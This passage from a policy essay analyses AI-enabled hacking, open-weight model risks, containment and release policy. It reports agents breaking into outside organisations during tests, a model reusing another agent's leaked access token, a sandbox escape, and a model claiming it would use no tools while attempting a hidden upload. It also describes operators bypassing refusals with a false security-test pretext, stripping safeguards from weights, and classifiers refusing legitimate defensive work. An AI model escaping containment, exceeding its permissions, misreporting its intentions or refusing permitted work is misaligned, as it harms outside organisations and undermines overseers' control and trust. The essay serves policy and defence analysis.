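OpenAI's forecast also covered other developers' closed models. Anthropic's closed models had already broken into three organisations during tests, so part of the forecast had nearly come true before OpenAI made it.

### What a matching score would leave out

An open-weight model that equalled GPT‑5.6 Sol on a hacking test might not be able to repeat the July attack, because the tests mostly measure one agent working alone and the attack involved hundreds of agents working together.

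The developer of an open-weight model, or anyone else with enough computing power and expertise, could train it to persist and cooperate, as OpenAI did with its internal model. But a high score on ExploitBench does not show that anyone has done so.

The tests are also easier than a real attack. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and the patch that fixes it, and "The Last Ones" includes a deliberately built route through its network. OpenAI's agents had to find their own way into a company that was using and defending its servers.

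Some of the omissions could make an open-weight model more dangerous than its score suggests. Evaluators give each run a fixed budget, but an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did in the network simulation, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent after ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 90 per cent after 22. These figures are very uncertain because they rest on a single success, and a real company may notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out. Still, reliability matters less to an attacker who can make many attempts against many targets.

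### Who could afford to repeat the attack

By a rough calculation from prices AISI published, a 100-million-token run of the network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other providers, so its own costs may have been different.

The table multiplies those prices by different numbers of agents. Eight is the most that ran at once in the attack on Taiwan described below, 700 is roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face, and 20,000 is a low reading of the "tens of thousands" that OpenAI launched in its tests. The last row allows ten times as many tokens, because OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products do.

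| Agents | Tokens for each agent | At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price | At GLM-5.2's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 million | $10 | $368 |
| 700 | 100 million | $833 | $32,200 |
| 20,000 | 100 million | $23,800 | $920,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 billion | $238,000 | $9.2 million |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates of what the attempts cost, and the attempts may all fail. DeepSeek V4-Pro is very cheap, but it did badly in the network simulation. A future model that matched the July agents might be larger and cost more to run.

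A government could afford to repeat the attack, and a successful ransomware gang probably could too. A small group could afford 700 agents with modest budgets, but it would need much more money if it had to launch 20,000 to find the few hundred that made progress. Its attack might cost less than the one by OpenAI's agents, since a group that has already chosen a target doesn't have to pay for thousands of agents to work on unrelated problems first.

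Anyone who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring has to run the model on machines they control. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. People can rent such chips, but running hundreds of agents at once would take many of them and someone who knows how to manage them. A group with fewer chips could run its agents in batches, which would be slower and give defenders more time.

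Models that can run on home computers are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If the same held for hacking, one agent with the July models' ability might run on a home computer by about July 2027. Running hundreds at once would take far more equipment.

### The attack on Taiwanese government systems

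Some people cite an attack on Taiwan in early July as proof that hackers already use open models this way. On 12 August the Israeli security company Dream published an analysis of about 1,400 files that the attackers had left in an online archive. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) gives the fullest account. Over about four days, an automated system ran up to eight agents at a time in 12 waves. It mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

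The system then targeted government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* says that it "hit" them, but CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying that the system was scanning them for weaknesses. A scan is a common first step in an attack, but it does not mean that anyone got in.

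Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that AI-assisted attacks had come from overseas. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry said the agencies had "handled" the incident. Experts suspect hackers from China, partly because the attackers' internal notes were in the simplified Chinese characters used there, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this.

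The attack was less autonomous than many headlines suggested. In *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a republished CNN report, the ministry describes a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and said that building such a system takes careful human adjustment. The Chinese state hackers that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had already automated most of their work, so this attack seems to differ from earlier ones only in degree.

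The reports also give a confused account of which AI the hackers used. Dream found two open-source *agent frameworks*, Hermes and OpenClaw. A framework is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, while the model decides what to do. The model can run on the attacker's own computer or on a company's servers, so an attacker with an open-source framework may still rely on a hosted model.

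TechRadar reports that the attack used "eight open-source AI models". This seems to be a mistake, since Dream described eight agents, which could all have run on one model. CyberScoop's article also mentions open-source models in its opening, but it names only the two frameworks. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted by TechRadar, points out that Dream's report does not identify the model. The Taiwan case is therefore not evidence that an open-weight model hacked a government, although one may have done so.

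The underlying models at first refused to carry out parts of the attack, and the operators got them to continue by presenting it as an authorised security test. This is slight evidence that the models were hosted, because someone running downloaded weights could have removed the refusals altogether. But an attacker with downloaded weights might also have used the pretext because it was simpler.

In a separate case, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek inside the Hermes framework. The hacker used DeepSeek's hosted service, which is easily confused with running the weights that DeepSeek publishes. The agent chose targets and tried to break in without further instructions, but none of its attempts fully succeeded. The hacker stole data from three organisations through manual attacks.

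Cyber Security News (2026) describes another campaign, in June, that prepared phishing attacks to gather intelligence on Taiwan. This time investigators identified DeepSeek V4-Pro as the model that planned attacks and wrote scripts. This is better evidence that hackers find open-weight models useful, but it does not show where the model was running.

Dream's report has other weaknesses. According to Hogue-Spears, its summary claims the attackers installed backdoors, but its detailed account says a login requirement blocked one. It also lists no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. The ministry's statement confirms the attack but not all of Dream's figures.

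Whatever model the hackers used, it did not need to be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Hogue-Spears found that Dream's report describes no previously unknown security flaw. The agents got in through predictable passwords and exposed systems, and at least one system let them move on without a further check. If the model was open-weight, it was probably no better at hacking than GLM-5.2, because Kimi K3 did not come out until 16 July.

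The attackers needed at most eight agents at a time to take thousands of personnel records. For an organisation with defences this weak, it matters little whether open-weight models match OpenAI's July agents in January or in May.

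## Why containment by one developer is not enough

OpenAI has strengthened its sandboxes and monitors since July, but these restrain only agents that run on OpenAI's systems. Once an open-weight model can do what the July agents did, people will be able to run copies of it where neither OpenAI nor the model's developer can see them. Some people will want to break into other organisations. Many more will have no such plans but will give their agents more access than they can safely control.

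### What a host controls and a publisher doesn't

The provider of a hosted model handles every request itself, so it has several chances to stop a harmful one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, uses classifiers to check both requests and answers, and analyses past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to allow that analysis, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

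A provider can also act against individual users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to improve its safeguards. A developer that had only published the model's weights would probably never have known about this use.

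| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse | Works on most requests, though some users get round it | Comes with the weights, but whoever holds them can remove it |
| Screen requests and answers | On every request | Only if the person running the copy chooses to |
| Monitor use | Yes | No |
| Ban a user | Yes, though the user may open another account | No |
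| Patch a weakness | For all users at once | Only for those who choose the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Within hours | Can stop offering it, but existing copies keep working |

The safeguards on an open-weight model still work for the many people who download it and never alter it, so Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, was overstating a little when he told CBS News that they are "effectively meaningless". But an attacker has every reason to remove them, and may not need to know how, because altered versions can be downloaded. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for versions that no longer refuse requests. An attacker needs only one good one, so it matters little that many are probably variants of the same few models.

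Cloud companies also host open-weight models, and they can monitor and ban their customers. But a customer who dislikes this can run the same model through another host or on rented machines, whereas the developer of a closed model can prevent such a move.

### The June recall

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic shows that a company can completely recall a hosted model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

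Anthropic patched the weakness that had prompted the order during the interval. It trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the model returned, every user got the new safeguards, including anyone who would have preferred the old version.

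If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the order. The department could have made Anthropic take down the download page and threatened Americans who kept sharing the files, but it could not have reached a copy on a private server in another country. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that, after publication, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

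The episode also shows the limits of recalling one company's model. The Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards had used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi series. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its product back. If the finding is right, the ability that had alarmed the government remained available throughout the 18 days in a model that nobody could recall.

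Anthropic objected that if one narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, new releases would halt across the industry. This is a reasonable complaint about the threshold for a recall, but the power to recall a model is just as useful when there is a stronger reason to use it.

### Can developers build safeguards that last?

The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it once the weights are published, so any lasting safeguard has to be built into the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that some defences supervise how people retrain a model or repair it afterwards. Only whoever hosts the model can use these defences, so a developer that publishes the weights has to make the model resistant to tampering before release.

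Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering (changes to a model's weights or internal workings). They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only versions that kept at least 90 per cent of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

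Every model failed against at least one kind of tampering, which pushed its harmfulness score above 0.74. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18 per cent on the general test, against 45 per cent for the undefended one. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. The best result cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, so a defence may stop an attacker who doesn't try very hard.

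Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter. The leading open-weight models are larger still, and *TamperBench* measured willingness to answer harmful requests rather than skill at hacking. However, nothing in the results suggests that larger models will be harder to alter.

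Even retraining on harmless data weakened the models' safeguards. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore, without noticing, make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous knowledge out of a model's training instead of teaching the model to withhold it. They removed documents that might contain biology relevant to weapons, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed biology but, as far as the researchers could tell, did as well as unfiltered ones on everything else.

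The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think collecting good material may be harder. The dataset they used and its accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset covered only a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous information.

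But the filtered models answered well in an "open-book" test, in which the researchers gave them the passage containing the missing knowledge. Adding another defence prevented this, but every defence they tried failed when they combined open-book access with retraining.

### Why filtering suits hacking poorly

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Weapons-related biology fits this description fairly well, but hacking doesn't, because much of it is ordinary programming skill applied to flaws in other people's code. A model learns how software fails from manuals, bug reports, discussions between programmers and the code itself. Removing all of this would make the model much worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

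A filter could still remove collections of ready-made attacks from the training data, but agents can often look up what they weren't trained on. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from published fixes that it could read as it worked, so filtering its training data could not have removed them. O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiments on biology, so I am only inferring how filtering would work for hacking, but I would be surprised if it worked nearly as well.

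Defenders also need the same knowledge as attackers. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that someone could exploit it. Anthropic's classifiers treat requests to find security flaws as ambiguous and block them on Fable 5, even though many come from people protecting their own software. Fortune (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in in July, it first tried an American model, but the model's safeguards made it useless for the job, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2.

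A developer that hosts its own model can partly solve this by treating customers differently, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5 to everyone else, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has to choose one set for both groups.

### Attackers and careless operators

The spread of agents' abilities creates two problems, and containment affects them very differently. One is deliberate misuse. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Axios that removing an open model's safeguards is "trivial" for anyone who wants to. Another expert expected ransomware crews, intelligence agencies and a "lone operator renting compute by the hour" to have the July agents' abilities soon. Sandboxes don't restrain these attackers, so the damage depends on their skill and budget and on how well the target protects itself.

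The other problem is accidents among operators, the organisations and people who run agents. A company that downloads a model doesn't get the developer's sandboxes, monitors or security staff, so it has to supply its own.

In early August the American security company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment developed by AISI and reached the internet. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, relaying Reuters, describes the model as bypassing its sandbox. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error and records no direct harm. The error makes the escape less impressive as hacking but more worrying as a sign of how well operators will contain such models. A specialist company was using a sandbox from a government institute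 that studies dangerous AI, and it still left a way out. Moonshot had already published the weights by then (Insurance Journal, 2026), so anybody could run the model with less protection.

Containment can depend on the operator even when the developer hosts the model. OpenAI has said that while AISI was testing GPT‑5.6 Sol in July, the model registered accounts with outside internet services and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. AISI considered these actions unsanctioned. OpenAI could not control AISI's test environment, but it could change the model or cut off access. Moonshot can do neither for the copies of Kimi K3 that other people run.

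### The Qwen model that tried to reach Beijing

In October the Canadian company Cohere reported a case that seemed to combine the two problems. It had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own machines. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) dates the incident to 23 October. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but instead of writing the rule, it examined its host machine and tried to upload a small file to one of Alibaba's storage servers in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet connection.

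News of the report raised fears of spying, because many organisations run open-weight models themselves to keep their data private. The evidence for spying is thin, since the file contained only placeholder text. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* describes the alternative explanation that outside researchers preferred, which is that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments. If those environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same everywhere.

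Critics also questioned Cohere's follow-up test. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete, and some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba. The result shows that the model had learned the addresses, but not how often it would use them unprompted. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere maintained that the original attempt happened without such a prompt, and published its raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour.

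Cohere sells models to governments, so it benefits if they distrust Chinese ones. But it published the records, which it would be unlikely to do if it had invented the incident, so the attempt itself seems real. Cohere acknowledges that it can't tell whether the attempt was left over from training or was a deliberate effort to "call home", and thinks that nobody outside Alibaba can.

The behaviour was also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to The Standard's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, which relays a Reuters report. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. This estimate assumes that ordinary work would trigger the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did.

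The model did not break into anything, so the case is very different from the attack on Hugging Face. It is weak evidence of espionage but better evidence about containment. Cohere's sandbox stopped the attempt, whatever its cause, but Cohere believes the same request could have got through from a developer's laptop.

### The chance that somebody's containment fails

A simple calculation shows why the number of operators matters. Suppose each operator has a yearly chance *p* of a serious escape, in which its agents break into somebody else's systems. It avoids one with probability 1 − p. If there are *N* operators and their risks are independent, they all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

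chance of at least one serious escape = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 50 operators each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a containment failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 63.6 per cent. If one operator eliminates its risk, the chance is still 62.8 per cent. That operator may have spent a lot of money to lower the total by less than one percentage point. If all 50 halve their risk, the chance falls to 39.5 per cent. To get it down to 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.2 per cent.

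These inputs are invented. The assumption that every operator is equally risky is also badly wrong at first, when one developer has a much more capable model than anyone else, because only that developer's agents can do the worst damage. The table compares the case of equal risk with two others in which the leader has a 20 per cent chance of a serious escape.

| Leader's risk | Risk at each of the other 49 | Chance of at least one escape | Chance if the leader becomes perfect |
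|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| 20% | 0.1% (before others catch up) | 23.8% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 2% (after others catch up) | 70.3% | 62.8% |

Perfect containment at the leading developer removes about four-fifths of the danger before others catch up, but about a tenth afterwards. OpenAI's repairs therefore matter a lot now, but they will become a smaller part of the solution as other models improve.

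The events of 2026 look more like the second row than the first. Models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta carried out the known break-ins at outside organisations during tests. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* mentions that such incidents had become common enough for someone to start a website, Felony Bench, to track them. Three companies out of the handful at the frontier is a far higher rate than 2 per cent a year. These companies were testing hacking with reduced safeguards, which most operators never do, but they also have the staff and records to discover an escape. Anthropic had to search its old records to find its three cases, and a small company without such records might never learn what its agents had done.

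The risks are also not independent if all 50 operators run the same model, because they share its flaws. In the extreme case, one flaw causes an escape at all 50 or at none. The chance of any escape in a given year would then be only 2 per cent, but there would be 50 escapes at once. The expected number is one a year whether or not the risks are independent. Agents can also make each other's escapes easier, as the access token in AISI's test suggests.

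The formula also doesn't account for deliberate attacks or for how bad an escape is. It shows how little one careful operator can achieve when many others run equally capable agents, but it can't predict the number of escapes.

### What restraint by one developer buys

A developer can also withhold a dangerous model. But if open-weight developers independently reach the same capability four to seven months later, withholding the model keeps that capability scarce for at most that long. The period may be shorter if another closed developer releases a similar model sooner or someone steals the weights.

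Those months are valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good model. Those repairs still work once attackers have one, provided people install them. If the developer locks the model away from everyone, it delays the problem without making anyone better prepared.

Pausing the training of new models has a different effect. If a developer is *L* months ahead and stops for *T* months while its rivals keep their pace, its lead shrinks to L − T:

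| Length of pause | Lead left from 4 months | Lead left from 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | About 3.5 months | About 6.5 months |
| Three months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Six months | Rivals lead by 2 months | 1 month |

Pauses as short as OpenAI's in August and September barely change the lead over open-weight developers. But the nearest rivals with closed models may be only weeks behind, so a long pause could put one of them in front. The pause would then do little to delay the spread of the capability, because open-weight developers would catch up with the new leader instead.

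A pause by one developer can still prevent accidents. If the leading developer's 20 per cent yearly risk is spread evenly over the year, stopping all the risky work for three months lowers that year's risk to about 15 per cent. The benefit lasts only if the developer uses the time to improve its containment. Otherwise it resumes the same tests with the same weaknesses, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

The L − T formula assumes that rivals don't depend on the leader, but some probably do. Suppose a third of their progress comes from copying the leader and stops when the leader pauses. During a three-month pause, they would make only two months of progress, so a six-month lead would shrink to four months instead of three. More generally, if a share *s* of their progress depends on the leader, the remaining lead is L − (1 − s)T.

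Nobody has published a good estimate of *s*. The main public evidence is Michael Kratsios's accusation of distillation against Moonshot. Fortune reports that he said outputs from Fable 5 had helped to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was publicly available only for about three days in June and then from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had roughly 18 days to use Fable 5's outputs. They could have helped in the last stage of training, but they can hardly explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. Moonshot could have learned more from older Claude models, which had been available for longer.

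If rivals do learn mainly from a leader's outputs, a training pause would not slow them much at first, because they could keep using the models it already sells. Withholding a new model would slow them more, since they could not learn from outputs they had never seen. The measured lag would then understate how long withholding a model keeps its capabilities scarce. But a developer that pauses training or withholds a model may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, who could then move faster. OpenAI's pauses were too short to show which effect is larger.

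## Measures that could reach many developers, and the dispute over open weights

If one developer's restraint gains only a few months, lasting protection has to come from measures that reach many developers. The most obvious measure is to stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering narrower steps. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the administration had weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Other reports suggested that officials might forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Within days of OpenAI's admission, the AI industry split over restricting open-weight models.

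### The case for open weights

A coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first, 77 by 27 July and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they offer mostly closed models. A month later OpenAI warned that open-source models would soon match its July agents. That warning is compatible with signing the letter, since a company can expect a danger and still think a ban is the wrong response.

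The economic case for open weights is that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an existing model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier.

On security, the signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may never learn how they fail. They add that if society relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. They also argue that open weights let many more researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models of comparable ability if attackers use advanced AI.

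Some of this fits the evidence well. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, and their developer took a week to notice. Hosted models can also fail to prevent misuse. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found on 18 November that its investigators could get workable plans for terrorist attacks from each of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

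Hugging Face's investigation is the signatories' best example. Its staff had to show a model large numbers of real attack commands to reconstruct the July attack. They first tried hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. These refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company as saying that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", while safeguards blocked the company's own forensic work. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. It noted that this also had the benefit of keeping the stolen credentials in the logs on its own systems.

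An American-based company needed a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models. This is a strong argument for keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights of a model that could repeat the attack, because GLM-5.2 could handle the investigation despite being about four months behind the frontier at hacking.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In early August he called for mandatory disclosure of AI-driven attacks. Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) also quotes his objection to holding back advanced models: "These problems happened on unreleased models."

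Delangue is right about the harm in July, which no one directed. A rule about publishing weights would have changed nothing, because OpenAI had not published the model's weights. His objection doesn't work for misuse, because publishing the weights gives an attacker the model.

### The case for limits

Dario Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought it pointless to ban American businesses from using Chinese models, since those businesses are unlikely to launch attacks. He wants the government to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

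The strongest reason to test open-weight models before release is that nobody can undo the release. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw when harm appears. But an open-weight model may be shown to cause harm only after thousands of people have copied it.

The disagreement depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous and how much harm publishing it would add. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose that a three-month delay deprives users of 3 units of benefit, that publishing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and that tests during the delay would catch half of all dangerous models. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 3 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 6 per cent. But if people can already download an equally capable model, publishing another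 may add only 10 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 60 per cent. Irreversibility therefore matters most for the *first* open-weight model to reach a dangerous level.

Amodei also disputes that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The example applies only partly to hacking, because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, though getting everyone to install the repair takes much longer.

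Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center think open weights are a likely source of serious harm. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defines such an event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. He expects it to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He considers good safeguards on closed models quite strong, though imperfect.

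Casper also expects an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT‑5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, based on a six-month lag in general capability. Mythos 5 was released on 9 June, so a six-month lag would end in early December, which fits his date. But Epoch AI has measured a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, so his estimate is reasonable but on the early side.

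Amodei and the signatories both oppose a general ban and want targeted laws against the unlawful copying of closed models. They disagree about whether a developer should have to show that a very capable model is safe enough before publishing it, or the government should have to show that it is dangerous.

### Who would profit

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheaper open rivals threaten its revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as left alone to defend a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Amodei's proposals could also help his company. Action against distillation would protect its products, and chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors. Large companies can also afford compulsory tests more easily than small ones, although Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities.

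Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain as a commercial plan. Amodei rejected the ban that would have protected the company most directly. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to cause the June order against its own models, and Anthropic lost 18 days of sales to that order. This doesn't prove that its motives were pure, because a commercial plan can backfire.

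Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. Microsoft hosts open models, though it also sells access to closed ones. The Next Web describes Delangue's position as convenient for a company whose business is hosting open models, but hard to dismiss after the attack. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which also signed, are nonprofits with no obvious commercial stake.

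Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits, and thinks worry about such limits is reasonable after what happened to Fable 5 in June. Nearly everyone involved in the dispute has something to gain, so examining motives can't settle it. Those motives are a reason to ask for evidence from outside the companies, such as tests by government institutes.

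### Testing before release

Pre-release testing can detect dangerous abilities in a model while its developer can still keep it private. An executive order of 2 June asked American agencies to set up a voluntary review and a classified benchmark for hacking ability. Tech Policy Press argues that any such programme should cover open-weight models, and that Congress should make it mandatory. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

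Evaluators have to test an open-weight model with the kinds of changes an attacker might make. Casper estimates that retraining a model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes testing whether a model's safeguards resist removal before anyone publishes the weights. But *TamperBench* found that none of the 21 models it tested resisted every kind of tampering. If regulators set a strict pass mark today, the test would probably amount to a ban on publishing any model with dangerous abilities, and the decision to publish would depend almost entirely on what the model can do.

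Evaluators need developers to hand over their models, and they need time to examine them. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, in The New Indian Express, says AISI's testing periods have reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. There is also no agreed standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in safety practice across developers and countries, and proposes tying each model's degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment.

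One developer abroad can defeat much of the purpose of such measures. OpenAI assessed the risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. Within weeks, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Governments can still download and test such a model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and warn defenders about what it can do, but they can't recall it.

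Testing requirements could also add to undirected harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a capability test, so requiring more such tests without better containment would create more opportunities for the same accident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* argues that regulators should watch development inside companies instead of checking a model once before it ships.

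In *Out of Bounds* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, blames the OpenAI incident on flaws in leading laboratories' security and in government oversight of AI. A summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, also titled *Out of Bounds*, lists enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports of breaches during testing, and stronger evaluation requirements. These measures would have applied directly to what went wrong at OpenAI, but they would do little about an attacker who runs a downloaded model, because someone planning a crime won't follow a containment standard.

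### Delayed or staged release

A developer can host a model for some months before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can withdraw or repair the model if something goes wrong, and defenders can use it to look for flaws in their own software. Moonshot planned a much shorter delay for Kimi K3, with the weights to be published 11 days after the model's release.

The gain from waiting depends on whether other open-weight developers also wait, and a single one that refuses limits it. Suppose three developers will match a frontier model after five, six and seven months. If only the first waits an extra three months, the second publishes at month six and the public gets the capability one month later. If all three wait the extra three months, the public gets it three months later, at month eight.

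In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and it released bigger versions in stages until November. In August two computer-science graduates published their own copy of the withheld version. The episode shows how quickly outsiders can end a delay, though not how much damage a delay would prevent, because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. A frontier model would take far more money to reproduce.

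Staged release mainly addresses misuse. It can reduce accidents among operators if the developer discovers bad behaviour while still hosting the model, but it does nothing about agents that escape before any release.

### Verified access for defenders

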